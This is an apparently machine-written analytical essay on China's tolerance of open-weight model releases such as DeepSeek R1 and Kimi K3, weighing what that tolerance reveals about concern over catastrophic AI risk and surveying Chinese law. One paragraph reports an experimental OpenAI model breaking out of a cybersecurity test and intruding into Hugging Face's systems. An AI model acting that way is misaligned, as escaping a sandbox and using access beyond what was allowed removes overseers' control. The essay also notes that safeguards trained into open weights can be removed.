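# What China's tolerance of open-weight AI releases shows about its concern over catastrophic risk

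## Open-weight models from China and the question their release raises

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's supervision. Since January 2025, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have released many of their strongest models this way. The leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the parameters of their strongest models secret.

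The Chinese government has allowed the releases. On 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot launched its largest model, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, The Wire China reported, he warned about how AI is advancing. People disagree about whether a government that permits such releases can be seriously worried about AI catastrophe, and some of the argument over American AI policy depends on the answer.

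### What a release hands over

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to any prompt. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers sells access through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Because every request passes through the company's machines, it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts and tighten its rules when a new kind of misuse appears.

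Once the weights are public, that supervision becomes optional. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese developers, points out that anyone can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app or API and adapt it to new uses. Most downloaders use this freedom to keep private data in-house or to tune a model to one trade. But they can also remove safeguards, as Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article. The developer's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers. Refusals trained into the model come with the weights, but further training can weaken or erase them.

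The developer also cannot take a release back. It can delete the download page, but copies remain on other people's machines, and it has no list of who holds them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that nobody has a full picture of where open models run. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A decision to release therefore has to allow for the tools and techniques people later build around the model, as well as the model as it stands that day.

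The size of the largest models somewhat limits who can run them. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 flagship, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which requires a powerful server with many graphics processors. But this limit weakens with time. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the frontier (the highest capability reached anywhere at the time) within a year or less.

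Licences do even less for safety. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, K3's licence requires companies that sell access to AI models and take in more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. This protects Moonshot's income, but it won't deter someone who is planning a crime.

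The lack of supervision can also help defenders. In summer 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

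People often call these models "open source", but strictly the term means releasing the code and training materials along with the weights, so that others can study how the developer made the model and reproduce it. Few developers release all of this, and Moonshot has not released K3's complete training data. Chinese official texts use *kaiyuan* (open source) broadly, often for open weights, and Xi's remark in Shanghai probably covers both kinds of release.

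### The main releases

Alibaba's Qwen family dates back to April 2023, but most people remember 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known company that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and its MIT licence allows nearly any use. The release shocked investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history.

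Others followed quickly; the dates here are from Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, on more permissive terms than some of its earlier models. Baidu, whose chief executive had loudly defended closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. By the end of the year, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models openly.

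In 2026 the models grew much larger. DeepSeek V4 appeared in April. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a month old at K3's launch, which puts its release around June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model. Moonshot opened it to paying users on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, as it had announced, so anyone in Beijing who wanted to stop the release had eleven days' public notice.

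By mid-October Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The trend is no longer entirely toward open release, as Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 closed.

### Adoption

Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of its downloads over the previous year at 41%, ahead of the American share. Meinhardt and colleagues put the Chinese share at only 17.1% between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. Both counts put China first, but they cover different periods and probably use different methods, since about half of all downloads go to models from individuals or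 groups with no clear home country.

However, downloads are a poor guide to the spread of powerful models and the danger they pose, though they are useful for judging commercial reach. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises a Hugging Face analysis of January to August 2026, which found that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and that no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. K3 is at least 2,800 times larger than any model with under a billion parameters.

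Usage figures are better evidence about the models that matter. According to a Mozilla count that Hall cites, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many models.

Price explains much of this. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models on local servers. It also describes how Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

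### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open ones are now. Because most of the leading open models are Chinese, this is also a rough measure of how far China is behind the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

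The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated a lag of about eight months, twice the previous estimate. CAISI's method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the difference between the two determines the model's probability of solving the task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about twelve times as high. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

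Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included benchmarks whose questions are not public, and V4 did worse on some of them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern across open models, which lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests deserve more weight because developers cannot easily train for them.

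K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to this result, but it was a narrow basis for the headline. A joint British and American assessment in the same month found K3 well below the leading American models at cyberattack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Later figures again suggest the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. The article also suggests that the gap could reach nine months, but this is a projection based on tighter chip controls and new American defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), not a measurement. Four to eight months is a fair working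 estimate of the gap in general capability, though both ends of that range are uncertain.

### The dangers at issue

The argument is mostly about two kinds of disaster. One is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons. Open weights bear directly on this risk because someone intent on harm gets the model without filters or monitoring.

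Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, though Chinese texts sometimes use the phrase more widely. Its link to open weights is less direct. Publishing a model's weights doesn't in itself make the model harder to control, and the system that broke into Hugging Face was closed. But a developer can shut down a misbehaving closed model everywhere at once, and nobody can do that with an open one. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself. Anyone who downloads a model can build one.

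### Who matters in Beijing

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies with different jobs:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of generative AI services offered to the public.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on the export of technology.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, drafts the five-year plans and steers industrial policy.
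- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which set out the risks that China's standard-setters see in AI.

Chinese officials and policy documents often use the word *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security". A translator into English has to pick one, and the choice can change what a sentence seems to be about. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection against stolen data, forbidden political content in a chatbot's answers, or a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Frequent use of the word is therefore weak evidence of concern over catastrophe, and readers need to check which dangers a document names.

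### Why the releases divide people who worry about AI

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want development to slow down, but they disagree about what China's conduct means for that hope. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over the Chinese Communist Party allows, since projects tied to the party would otherwise pull ahead. Strong open models from China suggest that this lead is short. Those who favour racing can also argue that a government that allows such models to be released worldwide would be a poor partner in any agreement on restraint.

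Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, objects to part of this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian argues that Americans keep confusing frontier capability, where China has consistently been months behind, with other matters such as how widely people use China's open-weight models.

The same releases also support the case for an agreement with China. If anyone in the United States can download a Chinese model, American rules for American companies will not contain a dangerous capability for long. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made roughly this point to Hall as a reason to doubt restrictions on American developers, but it is an equally good reason to seek limits that bind developers in both countries. Such limits are worth seeking only if Beijing might keep to them, and that depends on why it has permitted the releases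 so far.

There are three main readings of China's tolerance of open-weight releases. The indifference reading is that Beijing permits them because it cares little about catastrophic AI risk. The strategic reading is that it wants the influence, adoption and industrial gains they bring. The measured-risk reading is that it takes the risk seriously but has judged the models released so far not dangerous enough to block.

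## What can be inferred when a government does not stop a release

The indifference reading usually rests on a short argument. A government that worried about AI catastrophe would not let companies hand powerful models to anyone who wants them. Beijing has let them, so Beijing isn't worried. This leaves a lot out, and the argument is easier to judge with its premises written down:

- Officials could have stopped the release.
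- They knew that models of this kind can be dangerous.
- They believed that releasing this particular model would add to the danger.
- If they had cared about the danger, they would have stopped the release.

The conclusion that officials were unconcerned follows if all four premises are true, but if any of them is false, officials may have cared a great deal. On its own, a release proves only that at least one condition for stopping it was missing, and that condition may not have been concern.

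### How each premise can fail

A government can stop a release only if it has the legal power and enough warning to use it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government has the power. How much warning it gets varies. Officials had eleven days' notice of Kimi K3's weights, but it isn't clear that any of them understood beforehand how capable DeepSeek's R1 was, and Webster thinks it probably surprised many Chinese officials as well as foreigners.

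Officials can also know about a danger in general without knowing that a particular model poses it, because finding out requires testing and some dangers appear only after release. But a government that cared about the danger would pay for tests, so if officials still knew nothing after two years of releases, their ignorance would be some evidence of indifference.

People most often skip the premise about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible. When Moonshot published K3, anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. If K3 gave an attacker little that those models did not, blocking it would have prevented little harm, even if all three models were dangerous. The first open model to reach a new level of ability is therefore a better test of a government's attitude than the models that follow it.

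Finally, officials who worry about a danger may still not block a release, because they think the benefits outweigh the risk or prefer a milder measure. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests, and Webster points out that Chinese officials might consider such measures sufficient. A ministry could demand them in private, and outsiders would see only that the release went ahead.

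### When a government would block a release

A simple decision rule puts these considerations together. A government blocks a release only if

weight × expected marginal harm > benefit forgone + cost of enforcement.

Expected marginal harm is the harm officials think the release would add for as long as copies of the model remain in use, adjusted for its likelihood. The weight is how much they care about each unit of that harm. The benefit forgone is what the country would have gained from the release, such as foreign users or influence. Enforcement costs include the companies' resentment as well as the work of policing them.

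When a government permits a release, an outsider learns that the harm officials expected from the model, weighted by how much they cared about it, was no greater than the benefit. This does not reveal the weight, which is what people want to know when they ask whether Beijing cares. A single permitted release is consistent with all three readings of China's tolerance. On the indifference reading the weight is small, on the strategic reading the benefit is large, and on the measured-risk reading the expected harm is small.

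Made-up numbers illustrate when the rule can separate a concerned government from an indifferent one. Suppose the benefit and the enforcement cost add up to 10, and a concerned government gives harm a weight of 1 while an indifferent one gives it 0.1.

| Expected marginal harm | Weighted harm, concerned government | Weighted harm, indifferent government | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | Both permit |
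| 50 | 50 | 5 | Only the concerned government blocks |
| 200 | 200 | 20 | Both block |

A worried government and a callous one act differently only when the expected harm from a release is between 10 and 100. Both permit the release below that range and intervene above it. So whether China's tolerance is good evidence of indifference depends heavily on how dangerous officials thought the models were.

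The example also shows why a government's tolerance of one model reveals little about how it would treat a stronger one. The concerned government in the top row would block the model in the middle row, but its decision to permit the weaker model would not have shown this. Beijing's acceptance of K3 is likewise poor evidence of what it would do with a model that could reliably help an amateur make a pathogen.

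Nobody can recall a published model, so a cautious government that is unsure of the danger has a further reason to block a release while it waits for more evidence. The simple rule ignores this reason. If the government permits a release while still very uncertain, this is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against concern than the rule implies.

A large enough benefit can also justify almost any release. If the right side of the rule were 1,000, even the concerned government would permit all three models. It would still give harm the same weight, but that would do little to help people harmed abroad. The weight may also depend on who gets hurt, since officials could care a great deal about a catastrophe inside China and much less about one elsewhere. A foreign government considering an agreement with Beijing often wants to know what Beijing would give up to prevent a given harm, and tolerance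 of releases is better evidence of that than of what officials privately fear.

### How much one release should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much a release should count. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. In this case:

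odds of concern after the release = odds of concern before it × (probability that a concerned government would permit it ÷ probability that an indifferent government would permit it).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks Beijing is equally likely to be concerned or indifferent, so the odds of concern are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a concerned government would permit a certain release with probability 0.7 and an indifferent one with probability 0.95. If Beijing permits the release, the odds of concern are multiplied by 0.7 ÷ 0.95, which makes them about 0.74 to 1. The probability of concern therefore falls only a little, from 0.5 to about 0.42.

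If a concerned government would permit the release with a probability of only 0.2, the ratio is about 0.21 and the probability of concern falls to about 0.17. Only the assumption about how a concerned government would behave has changed.

Many of the arguments about tolerance differ over this assumption. A person who thinks K3 is already dangerous will naturally choose something like 0.2. But the figure should reflect how dangerous Chinese officials thought K3 was, and they may have disagreed. Webster raises a similar doubt about the whole question. He writes that treating Beijing's inaction as a puzzle presupposes some reason to have expected action. He compares this to American scholars' habit of asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer, when they might have done better to study how Chinese politics works.

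There is no good comparison to show how other concerned governments behave in the same position. The best American models are closed, as Webster (2026) notes in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, so nobody has seen whether the US government would stop an open release.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who was 80% confident that Beijing is concerned, perhaps after reading its official documents, would drop to about 75% using the first pair of numbers.

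With the same numbers, a blocked release is much more informative than a permitted one. A concerned government that permits the release with probability 0.7 blocks it with probability 0.3, while the indifferent government blocks it with probability 0.05. A block therefore multiplies the odds of concern by six, raising the probability of concern from 0.5 to about 0.86. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* calls a government limit on open releases "a revealing indicator of what officials are worried about".

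Governments also restrict technology for commercial reasons. If a government unconcerned about catastrophic risk would block the release with probability 0.2 to keep a valuable model from foreign rivals, a block raises the probability of concern only to 0.6. The stated and likely motives for a restriction therefore matter as much as the restriction itself.

### Why five releases are not five pieces of evidence

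Beijing has permitted many releases, including R1, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, but counting each one as new evidence could overstate the case against concern. If each of these five multiplied the odds of concern by 0.74, the probability would fall from 0.5 to about 0.18, and repetition would have turned weak evidence into fairly strong evidence.

This calculation is valid only if the government decided each case independently, which is unlikely. If officials permitted R1 because they thought open models were not yet very dangerous, they probably permitted K2 for the same reason. In the extreme case, if one judgement settled all five releases, an observer who has seen the first learns nothing from the other four, and the probability stays at 0.42.

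The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that, after permitting the first release, a concerned government permits each later one with probability 0.95, and an indifferent government does so with probability 0.99. After five releases, the probability that the government is concerned falls to about 0.38, with the last four together lowering it less than the first did.

Later releases provide some new evidence when the models are more capable. Beijing had more reason to stop K3 than R1 because a stronger model could plausibly do more harm. If Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models, and tests showed that these gave real help to people planning mass harm, a concerned government would be less and less likely to permit each one. Continued tolerance would then become strong evidence of indifference, because of the danger of the latest models rather than the number of releases.

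### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Xi Jinping warned in Shanghai about how AI is advancing. A government that didn't care could have issued the same warning, even though it looks like more direct evidence of concern.

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in connection with war. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives a simple model of why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. State A decides how much of a disputed good to take from state B, and B can accept the loss or fight. A does not know how much B would dislike a war. Before A moves, B can make any announcement without penalty.

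Fearon shows that, unless A is choosing at random, A will take the same amount whatever B announces. If A took less after a fierce announcement, B would always make one, whether or not it was willing to fight. The announcement would then be cheap talk, so A would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to take less.

A signal is informative only if it has a downside that might deter a less determined state from sending it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties. He uses the crisis before the First World War to show why words alone are a weak signal. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to say it whether or not it was true. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some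 blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia did go to war, which shows that such a warning can be sincere even though the listener has no way to tell.

Fearon allows that if two sides deal with each other often enough in similar situations, each can build a reputation for meaning what it says. Chinese statements to foreign governments about AI risk may therefore gain some credibility over years of talks, provided Beijing's later conduct matches them.

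*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it, or they can sink costs by accepting a loss immediately. If Beijing publicly promised to block any model above a stated level of danger, it would tie its hands to the extent that breaking the promise would embarrass it before a Chinese audience. It would sink costs if it blocked a release that was about to win Chinese companies many foreign customers.

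Tolerance does neither. An indifferent government sees no loss in tolerating a release, while a concerned government accepts whatever harm it expects to follow. By Fearon's test, tolerance can reveal indifference only when a concerned government would find that harm too great to accept. In the numerical example, this is the range between 10 and 100. What tolerance reveals therefore depends on how dangerous officials thought the models were.

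Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* between signals, which an actor can send with little sacrifice, and indices. An index, according to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, is behaviour that can't easily be faked because it requires too much sacrifice or is too integral to the actor. Observers use it as evidence whether or not the actor meant to tell them anything.

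Jervis argued that signals get their meaning from convention. During the Cold War, dispersing strategic bombers meant that a country was moving closer to nuclear war, largely because both sides understood it that way. Jervis suggested that the United States could just as well announce that raising a mushroom-cloud flag over a missile base meant it was taking an event very seriously. Goddard and Krebs discuss these examples in an essay in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022).

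Xi's warning about AI and his call to encourage open source are both signals in this sense. Tolerance of open-weight releases is closer to an index, because it is part of how China governs its AI industry and officials could have chosen it without a foreign audience in mind. But it reflects how officials weighed harm against benefit, so it is only indirect evidence of how much they care about harm.

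Jervis also thought that governments try to change what observers infer from an index, which he called "coupling" and "decoupling". Someone who presents open release as proof of recklessness is coupling release with recklessness, and an official who presents it as generosity toward poorer countries is trying to decouple them. Similarly, if foreigners began to treat every blocked release as proof of concern, a government that wanted to appear concerned could block a model with little commercial value. Observers should therefore ask how much the government gave up by blocking a release before they give the block much weight.

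Official statements still have some value as evidence. Goddard and Krebs stress that, in Jervis's view, leaders rarely take other governments' explanations at face value but almost never ignore them. A detailed technical document written for Chinese companies is also better evidence than a speech to foreigners, because its writers have less reason to say things for effect.

In a later article, *War and Misperception*, Jervis distinguishes misjudging a state's motives from misjudging the situation it faced. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, he writes, decision-makers usually conclude that they misjudged its motives. An American who dislikes the Chinese releases is therefore likely to blame Beijing's values before considering what officials knew or what China would have lost by banning them.

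An observer's job also affects what they infer. Yarhi-Milo (2013) argued that personal biases and organisations' interests and practices affect which indicators people treat as credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies can judge the same adversary differently. Trade officials and AI safety researchers probably also interpret China's releases differently.

### One government, many offices

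The decision rule and the Bayesian example both assume that Beijing has one set of beliefs, and it plainly doesn't. In July 2026, as *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* recounts, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models, including open ones. Later that month, Xi told the Shanghai conference to encourage open source. Someone trying to infer Beijing's view would expect restrictions based on the meetings but more releases based on the speech. Both may have been accurate evidence about different parts of the government.

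How much tolerance reveals therefore depends on how many offices have to agree before anyone blocks a release. Suppose that there are three, that all of them are concerned, and that each independently favours blocking a certain model with probability 0.6. If all three must agree, the government blocks the model with a probability of only about 0.22. If any one of them can block it alone, the probability is about 0.94. Using 0.95 again for an indifferent government and starting from even odds, a permitted release lowers the probability of concern to about 0.45 in one case and 0.06 in the other. The officials are equally worried in both. (These numbers are also illustrative, and real ministries influence each other, but the size of the difference is worth remembering.)

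A release may also go ahead by default, without anyone having decided to allow it. An office that worries about pathogens may have no authority over software, while the office with that authority may worry mainly about political content. Such a release would show something about how well China is organised to deal with the danger, but it would not show that the country's leaders had considered the risk and dismissed it.

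Outsiders see only the releases that companies wanted to make and went through with. If an official quietly discouraged a company from publishing a model, or if the company expected a refusal and never asked, the result would look like a business decision. The government may therefore be less tolerant than the published models suggest. When Alibaba kept its strongest model closed in spring 2026, some observers wondered whether the government was behind it. DeepSeek and Moonshot then released powerful models openly, so Alibaba probably acted for its own commercial reasons. Still, outsiders could easily mistake government pressure for company strategy, or the reverse.

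Some scholars respond to such problems by giving up on motives. O'Mahoney, who writes on how to explain what states do, describes this as one of three approaches. Researchers can assume a reason and see how much behaviour it explains, look for causes above the level of any individual's reasons, or use evidence to decide between possible reasons. He warns that too much scepticism about such evidence leaves people understanding less about why things happen.

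The assumption that the Chinese government acts as a single decision-maker is weak for R1, which few people saw coming, but stronger for K3. Officials had public notice of K3, and the country's leader spoke about open source ten days before the weights appeared. If senior officials had strongly wanted to stop the release, disagreement between ministries probably would not have prevented them. K3's release is therefore the best evidence so far of what Beijing as a whole was willing to accept, though only for a model as dangerous as officials believed K3 to be.

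## The legal powers Beijing had over open releases

The argument that Beijing's tolerance of open releases proves indifference to catastrophic risk depends on officials having been able to stop them. Before October 2026, no Chinese rule specifically required a company to get permission before publishing a model's weights. But Beijing had rules for chatbots, broad security laws and a record of using general powers to intervene in technology companies.

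### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC and six other central government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there.

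The Measures do not mention publishing weights. They regulate services that generate content, and a file of weights generates nothing until somebody runs it. On the most natural reading, a lab that only uploads a model for foreign developers falls outside the Measures, while a company that uses the same model to build a public chatbot in China has to comply. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, a commercial guide for companies entering the market, warns that deploying a model independently or modifying its weights may require a full filing with the regulator. The duty therefore falls on whoever offers the service in China, and nobody has it if the model is run abroad for foreign users.

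The exclusion of research was deliberate. A line-by-line comparison by the law firm Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that a draft from April 2023 had named research and development in its opening definition of what the rules covered. Three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), explain in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the regulators then took up public comments and expressly excluded work not offered to the domestic public. The lawyers thought this greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally. Neither reason has much to do with open weights, and the regulators made the change eighteen months before DeepSeek released R1.

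### A chatbot and an upload

Suppose a Chinese lab has trained a large model and wants to launch a chatbot for the mainland public and also publish the weights on Hugging Face.

The chatbot comes under Article 17, which requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this to nearly all generative AI products for the public. The newsletter Pekingnology noted that the final text, unlike the draft, doesn't explicitly require companies to file before launch, but regulators have been stricter in practice.

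*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes that practice from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lab normally starts with an algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. It then makes a separate filing for the large model, with a report on its own security assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace authority test accounts so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch. If the CAC is dissatisfied, the lab retunes the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail this process but can be stuck in it for a long time.

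Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many companies merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators made registration work like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan to the extent that they show the CAC could keep a public chatbot offline. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered another 435 applications or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

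Since November 2025, a national standard has also backed the filings. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and those that clearly invite illegal content, but answer all others. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

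After launch, the lab must stop illegal outputs, act against users who break the law and explain its training data to inspectors on request. If it refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service.

A lab can upload weights to Hugging Face without notifying the CAC, handing over test accounts or waiting for an answer. Once the weights are public, regulators have no service to suspend.

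The two routes overlap because many labs offer their models both ways. The 90% requirement applies to what the model itself produces before further processing, so the domestic tests examine the model as well as the filters around the app. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to paying users eleven days before it published the weights. If those users included the mainland public, the CAC had grounds to examine K3 before anyone could download it. But a lab could publish a different version from the one it filed, and Bit Wise's sources all expected the tests to focus on content security.

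Filing also gives the CAC some leverage over uploads. A lab that earns money from mainland users needs the CAC to accept its chatbot. An official who wanted to delay an open release could hold up that filing or tell the lab he might, and the lab would have had good reason to listen. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

### Security laws and the export catalogue

The Interim Measures refer regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law for penalties. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes provisions on AI and is more closely aligned with the other two, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). These laws gave officials more ways to question or punish an AI company, but they did not create a routine check on publishing weights.

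Some officials apparently wanted to go further. At Ministry of Commerce meetings with AI companies that became public in July 2026, they suggested using the National Security Law to punish people who leak or steal AI technology (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, citing Reuters). Such a penalty would apply more naturally to an employee who sold secret weights to a foreign rival than to a company that chose to publish its own.

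Export control was a more natural way to regulate open releases, since uploading weights to a foreign site plausibly counts as exporting technology. MOFCOM has regularly added to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports since 2001. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that additions in the last several years were mostly technologies for processing and manufacturing rare earths, magnets and battery materials. Large AI models were not on the list, so a lab did not need an export licence to publish one.

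MOFCOM could have proposed adding them at any time before it finally did so in the October 2026 draft. It would first have had to define what counts as exporting a model, which ChinaTalk notes is harder than defining the export of a piece of metal. But that is a drafting problem the ministry had the authority to work on much earlier.

### Manus and the travel limits

In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus was founded in China but had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, the NDRC then led a security review, and the parties had to reverse the deal. ChinaTalk explains that the authorities used their power to review investments. The export catalogue had no entry covering the sale. The October draft would in effect write the Manus precedent into the export rules.

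So Beijing did have a legal basis, though a very general one, and used it against a company that had already left the country. A lawyer who spoke to Bit Wise about AI filings described a similar sequence: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The Manus case is an imperfect guide to open releases. Officials had months to examine the sale and could undo it after the parties had signed, but they would have had to stop Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The case also suggests that Beijing wanted to keep valuable technology out of American hands, which is a different concern from catastrophic risk.

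Officials can also pressure the people who run a lab. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives were under travel restrictions. The reports don't establish who ordered the restrictions or why, so they are weaker evidence than the Manus case. If they are accurate, the state already had leverage over the leaders of the best-known open-weight developer and had used it for something other than stopping releases. Those executives would be very unlikely to publish a model after a clear private instruction not to.

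Meinhardt and colleagues also cite the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020 as a reminder of how tightly Beijing wants to control the private technology sector. In December 2025, they thought a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open-weight development quickly. That seems right, since a government that can reverse a foreign takeover and keep executives in the country could probably have stopped most releases it knew about in advance.

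### Drafts of an AI law

China doesn't have a general AI law, though scholars have written several drafts. Such a law could regulate developers before anyone offers their models as a service.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, proposed both support for open source and duties for the developers of large models. Article 19 of their draft would have the state build up an "open source ecosystem" and encourage companies to publish source code. It leaves much of the governance to licences and industry norms, including who is responsible for what. But the draft also creates a category of "critical AI", which includes foundation models above levels of computing power, parameters and use that are to be set later. Foundation models are large general models on which others build.

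A model as large as K3 could well qualify. Its developer would have to set up a security management unit, assess risks at least once a year, tell users about any it found and keep an emergency plan. Providers would also have to register. Some of these provisions depend on the developer still controlling the model. Article 56 lets developers interrupt a system's operation in an emergency, but an open-weight developer can do this only for the copies on its own servers. An assessment before release would be much more useful for open weights than an emergency plan. Article 42 requires an assessment before a developer provides "products and services", but the draft does not specify whether a free download counts.

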